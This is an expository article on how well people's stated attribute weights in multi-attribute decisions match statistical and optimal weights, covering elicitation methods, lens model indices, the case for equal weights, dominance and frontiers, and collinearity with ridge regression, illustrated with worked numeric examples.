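# How well people's stated attribute weights match the best statistical weights, and when they can be trusted

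## What attribute weights are and how their accuracy is judged

An attribute weight is a number for how much one feature of an option counts towards its overall value. *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making* (Shanteau, 1980) uses the example of a person choosing a used car, who might look at mileage, styling and seating capacity. If the person cares most about mileage, it has the largest weight. Admissions officers, lenders, doctors and government planners all make similar choices. Researchers can ask people for their weights directly, which yields stated weights, or estimate the weights from data, which yields statistical weights.

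Researchers have argued for decades over how well stated weights match statistical ones. In 1971 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the evidence and found serious discrepancies between the weights people stated and the weights computed from their judgments. By 1978 decision analysts were arguing the reverse. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) concluded that people in many laboratory and field settings state weights consistently and accurately. Researchers disagree partly over what "accurately" means, since a stated weight can be compared with several things.

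### The additive model

Nearly all of this research rests on one equation. An option's overall score, its composite, is the sum of its attribute scores, each multiplied by a weight:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the option's scores on k attributes, and w₁ to wₖ are the weights. Analysts usually rescale the weights to add up to 1. As Shanteau points out, this means that a buyer who gives more weight to styling must give less to another attribute.

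Suppose a buyer scores two cars from 0 to 100 (best) on each attribute. Car A gets 80 for mileage (miles per gallon), 40 for styling and 50 for seating. Car B gets 50, 90 and 60. With weights of .5 for mileage, .3 for styling and .2 for seating, car A's composite score is 40 + 12 + 10 = 62 and car B's is 25 + 27 + 12 = 64, so the buyer should take car B. If the attribute scores stay the same but the buyer moves a tenth of the total weight from styling to mileage, the composites become 66 and 60, and the buyer should take car A.

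Adding up scores like this assumes that strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on another. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns officials about this and mentions a partial remedy, which is to set minimum levels and drop the options that miss them before scoring. The equation also assumes that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the other scores are, which can be false. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, imagines a house buyer who values extra space in a cheap house, because there is money left over for parties, but who sees only extra cleaning in an expensive one. No fixed number of points for space could represent that buyer's preferences. John and Edwards concede that most real choices are non-additive, risky or both, but argue that the additive model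 approximates more complicated models well and that the extra parameters are often not worth the effort.

### How people state weights

Decision analysts ask the question in many ways. The table shows six, with the answers that one buyer whose views never change might give for mileage, styling and seating, in that order.

| Method | What the person does | Answers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Puts the attributes in order of importance | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | .50, .33, .17 |
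| Ratio judgments | Gives the least important attribute 10 and scores the others by how many times more important they are | 25, 15, 10 | .50, .30, .20 |
| Dividing 100 points | Spreads 100 points over the attributes | 50, 30, 20 | .50, .30, .20 |
| Swing weighting | Imagines a car that is worst on everything, gives 100 to the attribute most worth raising to its best level, and rates the other worst-to-best changes against that one | 100, 60, 40 | .50, .30, .20 |
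| Trade-offs | States how large a gain on the most important attribute would equal a worst-to-best change on each of the others | 100, 60, 40 points of mileage | .50, .30, .20 |
| Pricing out | Names a sum of money for a worst-to-best change on each attribute | £1,500, £900, £600 | .50, .30, .20 |

Unlike the other methods, ranking doesn't show how far apart the attributes are in importance, so the analyst has to supply the distances by formula. The weights in the table come from reversing the ranks (3, 2, 1) and dividing each by their sum. Another formula uses the reciprocals of the ranks (1, ½, ⅓) and would give .55, .27 and .18. John and Edwards saw little theoretical or empirical reason to prefer one conversion over another.

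Ratio judgments can be checked for consistency in a way that a bare ranking cannot. If someone says mileage is twice as important as styling, and styling twice as important as seating, they should also say mileage is four times as important as seating. If they do not, an interviewer can ask them to revise their answers.

The last three methods base the question on actual differences between options. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, treats swing weighting as the critical element of the procedure because it accounts for both the importance of a criterion and the size of the gap between the best and worst options on it. Weights depend on that gap, so "mileage matters most" is incomplete without saying how much the cars differ in mileage. Trade-offs and pricing out are even more concrete, but some changes are hard to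 value in money, and the trade-off method can require people to imagine options that are best on one attribute and worst on all the others, even if no such option could exist.

### How analysts infer weights from judgments

It is also possible to avoid the word "importance" altogether. The person gives an overall rating or price to each of a series of whole cars, and the analyst then looks for the weights that best reproduce those answers. The usual tool is multiple regression, which fits the equation

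Yₛ = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + error

where Yₛ is the person's judgment of a car, the x's are the car's attribute scores, and the b's are the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible over the whole series. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are comparable with stated weights.

This method needs far more judgments. In his 1969 study of stockbrokers, Slovic described companies by eleven features with two levels each, which makes 2,048 possible companies. He used only 128 of them, on the assumption that interactions among three or more features were negligible. A stockbroker still had to make 128 judgments, whereas stating weights would have taken only eleven numbers.

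An analyst can run the same regression on real outcomes, for example by replacing the person's rating of each car with the price it later fetched at auction. The resulting weights are the optimal weights for that criterion, meaning the ones that best predict auction prices from the same attributes. The two regressions, one on the person's ratings and one on the outcomes, are the mathematical form of the lens model. The name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured the attributes (his term was "cues") as a lens through which a person views something that cannot be observed directly. Psychologists still use the two equations. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) treats them as the established approach and compares a new model of the judgment process with them.

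### Three kinds of agreement

Convergent validity is the degree to which different methods yield the same weights, and it can be measured without knowing the correct weights. *Comparison of weighting judgments in multiattribute utility measurement* (1991) measured how closely results agreed when 200 people weighted the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites by the ratio, swing, trade-off and pricing-out methods. It also reported a test of "external validity", but that test used another set of elicited weights as its standard, so it too compared opinions with opinions. High convergence is only partly reassuring, because several methods can share the same mistake.

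Self-insight is how well a person's stated weights match the weights behind their own choices. It is measured by comparing the stated weights with those from a regression on the person's judgments. A mismatch may come from the judgments rather than the stated weights, because overall judgments are unreliable. People struggle to combine many pieces of information at once, and John and Edwards remark that nobody would need a model if overall judgments were a valid standard.

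Criterion validity is the extent to which stated weights match an outside standard. It only makes sense for judgments that can be right or wrong. In Morton's account, value starts from preferring one thing to another, and nobody can observe from outside how strong that preference is. A buyer who simply likes handsome cars is not making an error, but a dealer who has to predict what cars will sell for at auction can be wrong.

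Suppose such a dealer states weights of .25 for mileage, .65 for styling and .10 for seating. She then rates a hundred cars for their likely price, and a regression on her ratings gives weights of .20, .70 and .10. A regression on the actual auction prices gives .80, .10 and .10. If the three attributes are uncorrelated and equally spread out, composites built from her stated weights correlate .996 with composites built from the weights in her ratings, but only .48 with composites built from the auction weights. Her self-insight is therefore close to perfect, but her criterion validity is poor. Asking her more carefully would not help, because she already describes her policy accurately and the policy itself is mistaken.

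People can also fail in the opposite way, by using good weights but stating different ones. In *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, John and Edwards (1978) taught nine students to price imaginary diamonds by showing them the "true" price after each guess. Three of the nine learned to price well, using weights close to those in the taught rule, but the weights they stated afterwards didn't fit their own prices or the rule very well. Evidence about one kind of agreement is therefore weak evidence about another, and a study that reports "valid" weights is hard to use unless the reader knows which kind it measured.

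### Achievement, consistency and the matching index

Lens model researchers use three correlations to keep these matters apart.

Achievement is the correlation between a person's judgments and the criterion. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, in which ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to an inkblot test. Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, and the median achievement was .47. Because achievement is a correlation, constant errors don't affect it, so adding twenty points to all of a clinician's estimates would leave that clinician's achievement unchanged.

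Consistency is the correlation between a person's judgments and the predictions of a regression fitted to those judgments. Someone who prices the same car differently on Monday and Friday will have low consistency, as will someone who strictly follows a rule that a weighted sum cannot capture. The correlation tends to be too high when there are few judgments, because the regression also fits some of the noise. John and Edwards corrected for this in the diamond experiments. Consistency is calculated without an outside standard. It also doesn't use the person's stated weights, so it does not measure self-insight.

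The matching index is the correlation between composites built from a person's weights and composites built from the optimal weights. Traditionally, the person's weights are inferred from their judgments, but the index can also use the weights they state, which John and Edwards call "pseudo-matching". The .48 in the dealer's case is a matching index for stated weights.

The three are connected. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the lens model equation, which under a simplifying condition reduces to

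achievement = matching × consistency × predictability

where matching is the version based on inferred weights, and predictability is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the attributes. The condition is that whatever the two regressions leave unexplained is uncorrelated. A person can thus fall short because the weights are wrong, because the judgments waver, or because the attributes do not contain enough information for anyone to do well.

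Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 78 papers covering 259 different judgment tasks. On average, achievement was .55, consistency .80 and matching .81. Matching was .71 in tasks with more than three attributes and .88 in simpler tasks, while consistency did not depend on the number of attributes. Greater complexity therefore seems to affect people's weights more than how consistently they apply them. These figures describe the weights implicit in people's judgments and don't directly measure whether people could have stated those weights.

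Matching can drop even when consistency does not. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* compared nurses' assessments of patients' risk from written cases with their assessments from realistic physical simulations. The nurses were less accurate with the simulations. The study found no difference in how consistently they applied their weights, but matching was lower, meaning that those weights corresponded less well to how the vital signs relate to real outcomes.

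The matching index compares composites because correlating the weights themselves can be misleading, as John and Edwards show with two sets of weights for two attributes, (.9999, .0001) and (.5001, .4999). The two sets correlate perfectly, as any two pairs of unequal weights do when the same attribute has the larger weight in both. Yet the first set nearly ignores the second attribute, while the other weights both attributes almost equally. If one car scores 100 for mileage and 0 for styling, and another scores 90 and 100, the first set gives composites of about 100 and 90 and the second gives about 50 and 95, so they favor different cars. If the attributes are uncorrelated and equally spread, the two sets of composites correlate about .71.

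Sets of weights that look different can also produce similar evaluations. In another of John and Edwards's examples, the true weights on four uncorrelated attributes are .40, .22, .20 and .18. One approximation, .40, .30, .20 and .10, gets the largest weight exactly right, and its composites correlate .978 with the true ones. A second, .48, .24, .16 and .12, gets every weight wrong, but its composites correlate slightly better, at .983. Equal weights reach .944. John and Edwards prefer to compare composites because a decision-maker seldom cares whether two rules are alike, only whether they lead to the same evaluations.

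That is persuasive for someone picking a car, but less so for someone who wants to know how important a person believes each attribute is, because inaccurate weights can still produce a nearly accurate composite. The correlation between composites also depends on which options are being scored. If the most economical cars in a showroom were also the best-looking, even the .9999 policy and the .5001 policy would rank the cars in almost the same order.

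## When different weights give the same ranking

The effect of correlated attributes on the agreement between two composites can be calculated exactly. If w and v are the two sets of weights and R is the table of correlations among the attributes, the correlation between the two composites is

r = w′Rv / √[(w′Rw)(v′Rv)]

The formula is for standardized attributes, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The numerator, w′Rv, is the covariance of the two composites. To compute it, the analyst multiplies each weight in w by each weight in v and by the correlation between the two attributes (1 when they are the same attribute), then adds up the products. The terms under the root, w′Rw and v′Rv, are the variances of the two composites, computed the same way but with each set of weights paired with itself. Dividing by the root turns the covariance into a correlation.

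Suppose one buyer weights mileage .7 and styling .3, while another weights them .5 each. If the two attributes are standardized and have correlation ρ, the variance of the first buyer's scores is .58 + .42ρ. The variance of the second buyer's scores and the covariance between the two buyers' scores are both .5 + .5ρ.

| Correlation of mileage and styling | Covariance | First buyer's variance | Second buyer's variance | Correlation of composites |
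|---|---|---|---|---|
| .8 | .900 | .916 | .900 | .99 |
| 0 | .500 | .580 | .500 | .93 |
| −.8 | .100 | .244 | .100 | .64 |

When economical cars tend to be ugly, most cars score about the same under equal weights, because a car that does well on one attribute tends to do poorly on the other. The cars still differ in their balance of mileage against styling, but only the first buyer cares about that.

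### The case for equal weights

The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out the general result in 1938, for the scoring of mental tests. *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) summarizes it: for k positively correlated attributes, the average correlation between any two weighted sums falls short of 1 by an amount on the order of 1/k. The stronger the correlations between attributes, the faster this gap approaches zero as k grows.

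In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan used the idea to explain why simple formulas predict better than experts. They compared human judges with several weighted sums on five prediction tasks, including sums with random weights. For the random weights, they fixed the direction of each attribute in advance, so that more always counted as better, but drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times per task. The table gives their results as reported by Dawes (1979) in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Each number is a correlation with the true outcome. "Judges' weights" are weights inferred by regression from the judges' own predictions, and the last column shows results for regression weights tested on cases that weren't used to estimate them.

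| Task | Judges | Judges' weights | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois graduate students, predicted by other Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
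| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

The judges' weights did better than the judges themselves in every row. But in the first four tasks, random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better, so whatever the judges knew beyond the direction of each attribute added nothing measurable. This weakens earlier writers' claim that a formula could extract an expert's sound policy from erratic judgments. The judges' weights were clearly better than random ones only with the ellipses, where people saw the right answer after every guess. Equal weights did better still. They have to beat the average random set, because averaging many random composites gives the equal-weights composite and cancels their separate errors. They also beat regression in three of the four rows where the comparison is available, since regression weights are unstable in small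 samples.

Dawes explains this with the phrase "flat maximum", borrowed from Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards, which means that predictive accuracy falls very little when the weights move some distance from their best values. Even if a two-to-one ratio is reversed, 2X + Y still correlates .80 with X + 2Y when X and Y are uncorrelated.

Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) worked out the lowest possible correlation between an equally weighted composite and any other positively weighted one. If every pair of the k attributes has the same correlation ρ, the square of this minimum is [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k. The minimum is .71 for two uncorrelated attributes and .74 for ten attributes that correlate .5 with each other, but only .32 for ten uncorrelated ones. It applies to someone whose true weights put everything on a single attribute, which is rare but does happen.

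Wainer (1976) went furthest, concluding in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that prediction very rarely calls for unequal weights. His theorem covers k standardized, uncorrelated attributes whose true regression weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between .25 and .75. It puts the expected loss from replacing them all with .5 at less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome. That figure is too small by a factor of two. The average squared distance from .5 over that range is 1/48, so the expected loss with three attributes is about 6% of the variance, not 3%. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, mention a published correction of Wainer's loss estimates but still call his conclusions tenable, which seems right for predictions of this kind.

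Under Wainer's conditions, the analyst must know which way each attribute points, and the attributes must correlate positively once they all point the same way. He tells analysts to discard any attribute whose direction they do not know.

### What high agreement reveals about a person's knowledge

This makes it hard to test stated weights with the matching index, because a person can score well by knowing only whether each attribute's weight should be positive or negative. If two people draw positive weights at random for two uncorrelated attributes, using the bell-shaped distribution that Dawes and Corrigan used, their composites will correlate .81 on average. With four attributes, the average is .72.

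By those figures, Karelaia and Hogarth's average of .88 for simpler tasks is better than random weights would score with uncorrelated attributes, but their .71 for tasks with more than three attributes looks no better. The comparison is rough, because the attributes in many of those tasks were correlated and because random positive weights always have the right direction for every attribute, which people in an experiment may have to discover. Still, a matching index of .7 or .8 is impressive only if random weights would score much lower on the same task.

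The composite scores of a person who ranks every attribute by importance may be hard to tell from those of a person who has no view and weights them equally. Newman compared equal weights with weights proportional to rank, for two to ten attributes. When the attributes are uncorrelated, the squared correlation between the two composites is 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For rank weights in this range, it never drops below about .79, which is a correlation of .89. A correlation of .9 between someone's composites and the optimal ones may therefore not be evidence that the person knows anything about the weights.

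### When the positive correlations disappear

The equal-weights argument can fail even when the only goal is prediction. Suppose an employer uses a written test to predict job skill, and test scores depend equally on skill and reading speed, which are unrelated. Reading speed alone doesn't predict skill, but subtracting it from the test score, in the right proportion, removes the part of the score unrelated to skill. Statisticians call an attribute like reading speed a suppressor variable. In this idealized case, the best weighted sum predicts skill perfectly, the test alone correlates .71 with skill, and an equally weighted sum of test score and reading speed correlates only .38.

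Gideon Keren and Robert Newman rejected equal weighting as a general method on these grounds in 1978. John and Edwards accept the objection and point out that suppressors involve negative correlations by definition. Wainer also tells analysts to look for suppression if large negative weights persist after they have scored every attribute in the right direction. Still, the tasks in Dawes's table suggest that equal weights often work well in practice.

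Decision analysts gave the more damaging reply, which concerns choice. If one car is at least as good as another on every attribute and better on at least one, it dominates the other, and a buyer can rule out the weaker car without thinking about weights. The cars that remain make up the Pareto frontier. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) argues that the real decision is only among these options, and that their attributes tend to be negatively correlated.

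With two attributes, if one car on the frontier has better mileage than another, it must have worse styling, or it would dominate the other. So the order of the cars on mileage is the exact reverse of their order on styling, and the rank correlation is −1. The ordinary correlation, which the composite formula uses, can lie anywhere between 0 and −1.

To find out where it usually lies, McClelland assumed frontiers of the form x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1, with both attributes running from 0 to 1. The exponent a sets how severe the trade-off is. At a = 1 the frontier is a straight line, and every gain on one attribute means an equal loss on the other. At a = 2 it is a quarter circle. At a = 8 it bulges so far out that one option scores .92 on both attributes, which leaves little trade-off. McClelland estimated the correlations from 5,000 simulated options scattered along each curve, and also derived how much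 value a chooser would lose by using equal weights.

| Trade-off | Correlation of the attributes | Most that equal weights can lose | True weight above which the top attribute alone does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (a = 1.1) | nearly −1 | 46.7% | .53 |
| Moderate (a = 2) | −.93 | 29.3% | .71 |
| Weak (a = 8) | −.73 | 8.3% | .92 |

The largest losses occur when the true weight is entirely on one attribute, but milder cases are more informative. If the true weights are .75 and .25, the best option on the quarter circle is (.95, .32), worth .79. Equal weights lead to choosing (.71, .71), worth .71, a loss of 10%. Reversed weights lead to choosing (.32, .95), a loss of 40%. Under a severe trade-off, equal weights lose 11% even when the true weights are .6 and .4.

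These results hold for infinitely many options along a smooth, symmetrical curve, with attribute scores measured without error. Real sets of options are finite and less evenly spread, but McClelland's two practical examples fit the pattern. Quality and cost (scored so that cheaper is better) correlated −.87 across eight undominated cars, and two desirable properties of police bullets correlated −.98.

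The correlations are weaker with more attributes, because a gain on one attribute can be offset by small losses on several others. If all pairs of k attributes have the same correlation, it cannot go below −1/(k − 1), which is −.33 for four attributes and −.14 for eight. In McClelland's simulations, the average correlation was close to that limit whatever the shape of the frontier. He also cites a Massachusetts school board dividing a fixed budget among four subjects. Across its six candidate budgets, the correlations between subjects ranged from −.96 to +.73 and averaged −.33.

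The evidence for this comes from simulation and example, and it shows only a tendency. Stillwell and Edwards use eight imaginary cars with randomly generated scores on four attributes. Four of the cars are dominated. Removing them lowers the correlation between one pair of attributes from .06 to −.89, but two other correlations rise, and the average over all six pairs falls only from .32 to .02.

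A larger simulation is more persuasive. In 1973, David Seaver generated 1,000 options with five attributes and found 100 that no other option dominated, called the frontier. Stillwell and Edwards reproduce the results. On the frontier, nine of the ten correlations between attributes were negative. Seaver's optimal weights were steep, in the proportions 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Composites with equal weights correlated .75 with the optimal composites over the full set and .51 over the frontier. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 are much too flat but in the right order, and their composites correlated .97 with the optimal ones over the full set and .96 over the frontier. Reversing the order of these weights gave correlations of .34 over the full set and −.16 over the frontier.

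### Ranking everything or picking one

A correlation between composites measures agreement over a whole set of options, but someone buying one car only needs the top-ranked car to be the best one or nearly as good. The correlation can be high even when the top-ranked car is a poor choice, or low even when it is a good one.

The correlation can overstate how much a person loses by using the wrong weights. On McClelland's quarter circle, if a person's true weights are .75 and .25, equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variance in the options' true values, a correlation of about .35, but the loss from choosing by equal weights is just 10%. The correlation can also understate the loss. If the buyer in Stillwell and Edwards's example has true weights of .4, .4, .1 and .1, the true and equally weighted composites correlate .90 over the four undominated cars. But the two composites rank different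 cars first, and choosing by equal weights loses 17.3% of the available value. The correlation is high because both sets of weights put the same two poor cars well below the two good ones.

Dawes defends the correlation on the ground that most social choices are comparative. A graduate school with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants it can get, and a good ranking identifies them. This is a valid point, and the argument from dominance does not address it. A school that admits twenty people cannot reject every dominated applicant, because the second-best applicant may be dominated by the best one and still deserve a place. Considering only the applicants on the frontier is enough only when there is one place to fill. McClelland would reply that the hard cases are still trade-offs, because no committee needs help choosing between an applicant with strong test scores and grades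 and one who is weak on both.

Both sides use the same example. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping people, but critics objected that the proposed one caused worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had experts score 80 bullets, and they weighted the properties equally because the policymakers could not agree on weights. The bullet they selected this way stopped people more effectively than the standard one and injured them less. The city adopted it, and Dawes presents the case as a success for simple addition. But any positive weights would rank that bullet above the standard one, since it was better on both counts, so the improvement does not show that the equal weights were right.

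Nobody can say how well they chose among the good bullets, because the council never settled its weights. Dawes counts eight undominated bullets. McClelland finds that only three could win under a weighted sum, because an undominated option can still lose to some rival at every set of weights. On scales from 0 to 1 for stopping power and avoidance of injury, the three scored (1, 0), (.28, .86) and (0, 1). Equal weights select the middle one. That choice kept at least 85% of the available value if the council's true weight on stopping power was .6 or less, but only 65% if it was .7.

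### How far the order of the weights will go

The losses fall sharply once the weights are in the right order. On the quarter circle, if the true weight is .25, any estimate from .1 to .4 secures at least 95% of the value. This is the best argument for asking people only to rank attributes, which is easier than asking for numbers. In symbols, with Rᵢ as the rank of attribute i and 1 as the most important, the two conversions used for the car buyer's ranks are:

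Rank-sum: wᵢ = (k + 1 − Rᵢ) / Σⱼ(k + 1 − Rⱼ)

Rank-reciprocal: wᵢ = (1/Rᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/Rⱼ)

For five attributes, rank-sum weights are .33, .27, .20, .13 and .07, and rank-reciprocal weights are .44, .22, .15, .11 and .09. The reciprocal formula puts more weight on the top attribute, and the weights then level off. Stillwell and Edwards also describe a rank-exponent formula, which raises each rank-sum numerator to a power z before dividing by the total. A z of 0 gives equal weights, and a z of 1 gives rank-sum weights. The analyst finds z by asking the person for the weight of the most important attribute.

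Stillwell and Edwards also suggest using that extra question to choose between formulas, by taking the one whose top weight is closest to the weight the person gives for the top attribute. This rule can choose the less accurate formula. In John and Edwards's example with true weights of .40, .22, .20 and .18, it would pick rank-sum weights, which match the top weight exactly, over the slightly more accurate rank-reciprocal weights.

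The same example shows how much the result depends on how attributes correlate across the options. The first column below is for uncorrelated attributes. The second applies the composite formula to the same weights when every pair of attributes correlates −.3. That is close to the lowest possible value for four attributes, so it is about what McClelland would expect on a frontier.

| Weights used in place of the true ones | Attributes uncorrelated | Every pair correlated −.3 |
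|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute only | .755 | .863 |
| Equal | .944 | .620 |
| Rank-sum | .978 | .904 |
| Rank-reciprocal | .983 | .970 |

Equal weights are nearly perfect in the first column but worst in the second, behind a rule that uses only one of the four attributes. The two rank formulas give similar results in the first column but different results in the second.

Results from actual decisions are similar. The Automobile Club of Southern California scored 24 cars on eleven attributes, with weights ranging from 20 for fuel economy to 3 for a small turning circle. Newman reanalyzed the Club's figures and found that the choice of best car depended on the weighting scheme. According to McClelland, equal weights led to a car that scored 59 on the Club's scale when one scoring 68 was available, a loss of 13%, while rank weights led to the same car as the Club's weights. For the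 police bullets, rank weights of .67 and .33 keep at least 88% of the value if the order is right. If the order is wrong, the loss can be much larger. For example, using .6 for stopping power when the true weight is .4 keeps only 64%.

### Baselines for a fair test

A researcher testing stated weights has to show that they beat a baseline someone could have produced without knowing the weights. Equal weights are the natural first baseline, and often the hardest to beat when attributes are positively correlated. On a frontier, almost any sensible ordering will outperform equal weights, so using them as the only baseline makes stated weights look too good.

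A single-attribute baseline covers that case, and it can be hard to beat in others too. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and tried to pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 44.4 firms correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 48 correctly, and only nine officers did better. The researcher should choose the attribute before seeing the outcomes, because picking the best of five ratios afterwards gives the baseline an unfair advantage.

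Random weights with fixed directions show how much of the agreement comes from direction alone. Dawes had already used random models to make this point against human judges in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. In John and Edwards's example, random positive weights would correlate .80 on average with the true composites when the attributes are uncorrelated. Stated weights with a correlation of .85 in that example would do better than random weights but worse than equal weights.

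If a person states weights of .50, .30 and .20, the researcher can also compute rank-sum weights from their order alone and compare the two sets. If the rank-sum weights do as well as the stated ones, there is evidence that the person knows the order of the weights but no evidence that they know the distances between them. The researcher needs to run every comparison on the options that people will really face. McClelland recommends taking the undominated options, trying each plausible set of true weights against each plausible set of estimates, and recording the value of the resulting choice as a share of the best available value. This is quick to do with a few dozen options, and it shows the researcher, before asking anyone for weights, how accurate the answers will need to be.

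## Why correlated attributes make the statistical weights unreliable

When attributes are strongly correlated, a regression can predict well even if its estimated weights are far from their true values. A person whose stated weights differ from the regression weights may therefore be right, so using the regression weights as the standard can make the test unfair, even with good baselines.

### How least squares divides the credit

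Suppose a dealer predicts auction prices from engine power and top speed, which correlate .9 across her cars. Power correlates .5 with price and top speed correlates .4. These validity coefficients each reflect the attribute's own weight and also the weight of the other attribute, since powerful cars tend to be fast. With all variables standardized, the least-squares weights b₁ (power) and b₂ (top speed) satisfy two equations:

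.5 = b₁ + .9b₂

.4 = .9b₁ + b₂

The solution is b₁ = .74 and b₂ = −.26. The regression predicts a lower price for the faster of two equally powerful cars, even though fast cars sell for more on average.

Adding the two equations gives b₁ + b₂ = .9/1.9 = .47, and subtracting them gives b₁ − b₂ = .1/.1 = 1. For any correlation ρ between the attributes, the sum of the weights is the sum of the validity coefficients divided by 1 + ρ, and the difference between the weights is the difference between the validity coefficients divided by 1 − ρ. At ρ = .9, an error in the difference between the validity coefficients therefore produces an error ten times as large in the difference between the weights. The sample gives a fairly good estimate of the sum of the weights for power and speed, but not of how to divide it between them, because few of the cars are powerful but slow or weak but fast.

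If top speed correlated .45 with price instead of .40, its weight would be 0 and the weight on power would be .50. If it correlated .50, both weights would be .26. Raising one correlation by .10 therefore changes the weight on top speed from negative to positive, and makes it as large as the weight on power.

Statisticians measure this instability with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of an attribute's variance that the other attributes explain. The factor is how many times larger the weight's sampling variance is than it would be if the attributes were uncorrelated. Here it is 1/(1 − .81), or 5.3. With 100 cars, the standard error of each weight is about .20, compared with .09 for uncorrelated attributes that predict price equally well. The 95% confidence interval for top speed runs from about −.66 to .13. The dealer would need more than 500 cars to estimate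 the weights as precisely as she could with 100 if power and speed were uncorrelated.

The predictions don't reveal this problem, because very different weights predict price similarly well. The least-squares composite correlates .51 with price, power alone .50, and an equally weighted composite .46. A dealer who stated equal weights would have a matching index of .90 but would disagree with the regression about whether speed raises or lowers the price.

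In experiments, researchers can see the error directly because they set the true weights. In one of the diamond tasks of John and Edwards, color and clarity correlated .86 over 100 stones. The pricing rule added 60 for each point of color and 20 for each point of clarity, plus random error, but least squares gave clarity a negative weight.

In field data nobody knows the rule behind the judgments, so a weight with an unexpected sign may look suspicious but doesn't prove that the weight is wrong. In 1973 Permut compared 14 people's rankings of ten qualities of an instructor with regression weights from their ratings of hypothetical instructors, and found an average rank correlation of only .55. Many of the regression weights were negative for qualities that presumably count in an instructor's favor. In their review, John and Edwards suspect that collinearity produced these negative weights,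 but they could not check because Permut did not report the correlations among the qualities.

### Ridge regression

One remedy is ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl introduced in 1962. The analyst adds a constant to each 1 on the diagonal of the table of attribute correlations and solves for the weights as before. This minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty equal to the constant times the sum of the squared weights. Large weights of opposite sign, which are typical of collinearity, make this penalty large.

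In the dealer's case, adding a constant of .2 changes the two divisors from 1.9 and .1 to 2.1 and .3. The sum of the weights falls only slightly, from .47 to .43, but their difference falls from 1 to .33. The weights become .38 for power and .05 for top speed.

| Constant | Power | Top speed | Correlation of composite with price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | .74 | −.26 | .51 |
| .05 | .56 | −.10 | .51 |
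| .2 | .38 | .05 | .49 |
| .5 | .27 | .10 | .48 |
| 1 | .20 | .11 | .48 |

Ridge regression deliberately accepts some bias in the weights in return for less sampling error, which tends to improve predictions for new cases. John and Edwards cite numerous simulations in which it predicted new cases better than least squares did.

An analyst can choose the constant by plotting the weights against it, in a plot called a ridge trace, and finding where they stabilize. John and Edwards chose .2 this way for the diamonds. The weight on color fell from .79 to .52 and the weight on clarity became positive, as it should have been, while the multiple correlation dropped only from .82 to .81.

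But analysts can disagree when they judge a plot by eye. The dealer's weight for top speed changes sign at a constant of .125, so an analyst who picks .1 and one who picks .2 will disagree about whether speed counts against a car. Cross-validation is less subjective because the analyst tries several constants and keeps the one that best predicts cases left out of the fit. But the values in the last column of the table differ so little that chance could easily decide which constant is chosen.

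Ridge regression can also make the weights worse. As the constant grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the validity coefficients, which can mislead. In John and Edwards's other correlated task, the pricing rule added 80 for each point of color and 10 for each point of clarity, but color and clarity correlated −.95. Clear stones therefore tended to have poor color and low prices. Least squares correctly gave clarity a positive weight, but ridge regression gave it a negative one. John and Edwards point out that the ridge weight agrees with the validity coefficient, but both contradict the pricing rule.

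### What people mean by "importance"

Even with perfect estimates, researchers would have to choose which statistic to compare with a person's answer. The table shows five candidates for the dealer's two attributes. John and Edwards discuss the first four, and analysts adopted the fifth later.

| Index | What it measures | Power | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares weight | Expected change in price per unit of the attribute, with the other held fixed | .74 | −.26 |
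| Validity coefficient | Correlation with price, ignoring the other attribute | .50 | .40 |
| Relative weight | The first index times the second, read as a share of the variance in price | .37 | −.11 |
| Usefulness | Explained variance lost by dropping the attribute | .10 | .01 |
| Average contribution | Explained variance the attribute adds, averaged over every order in which the attributes could enter the regression | .18 | .09 |

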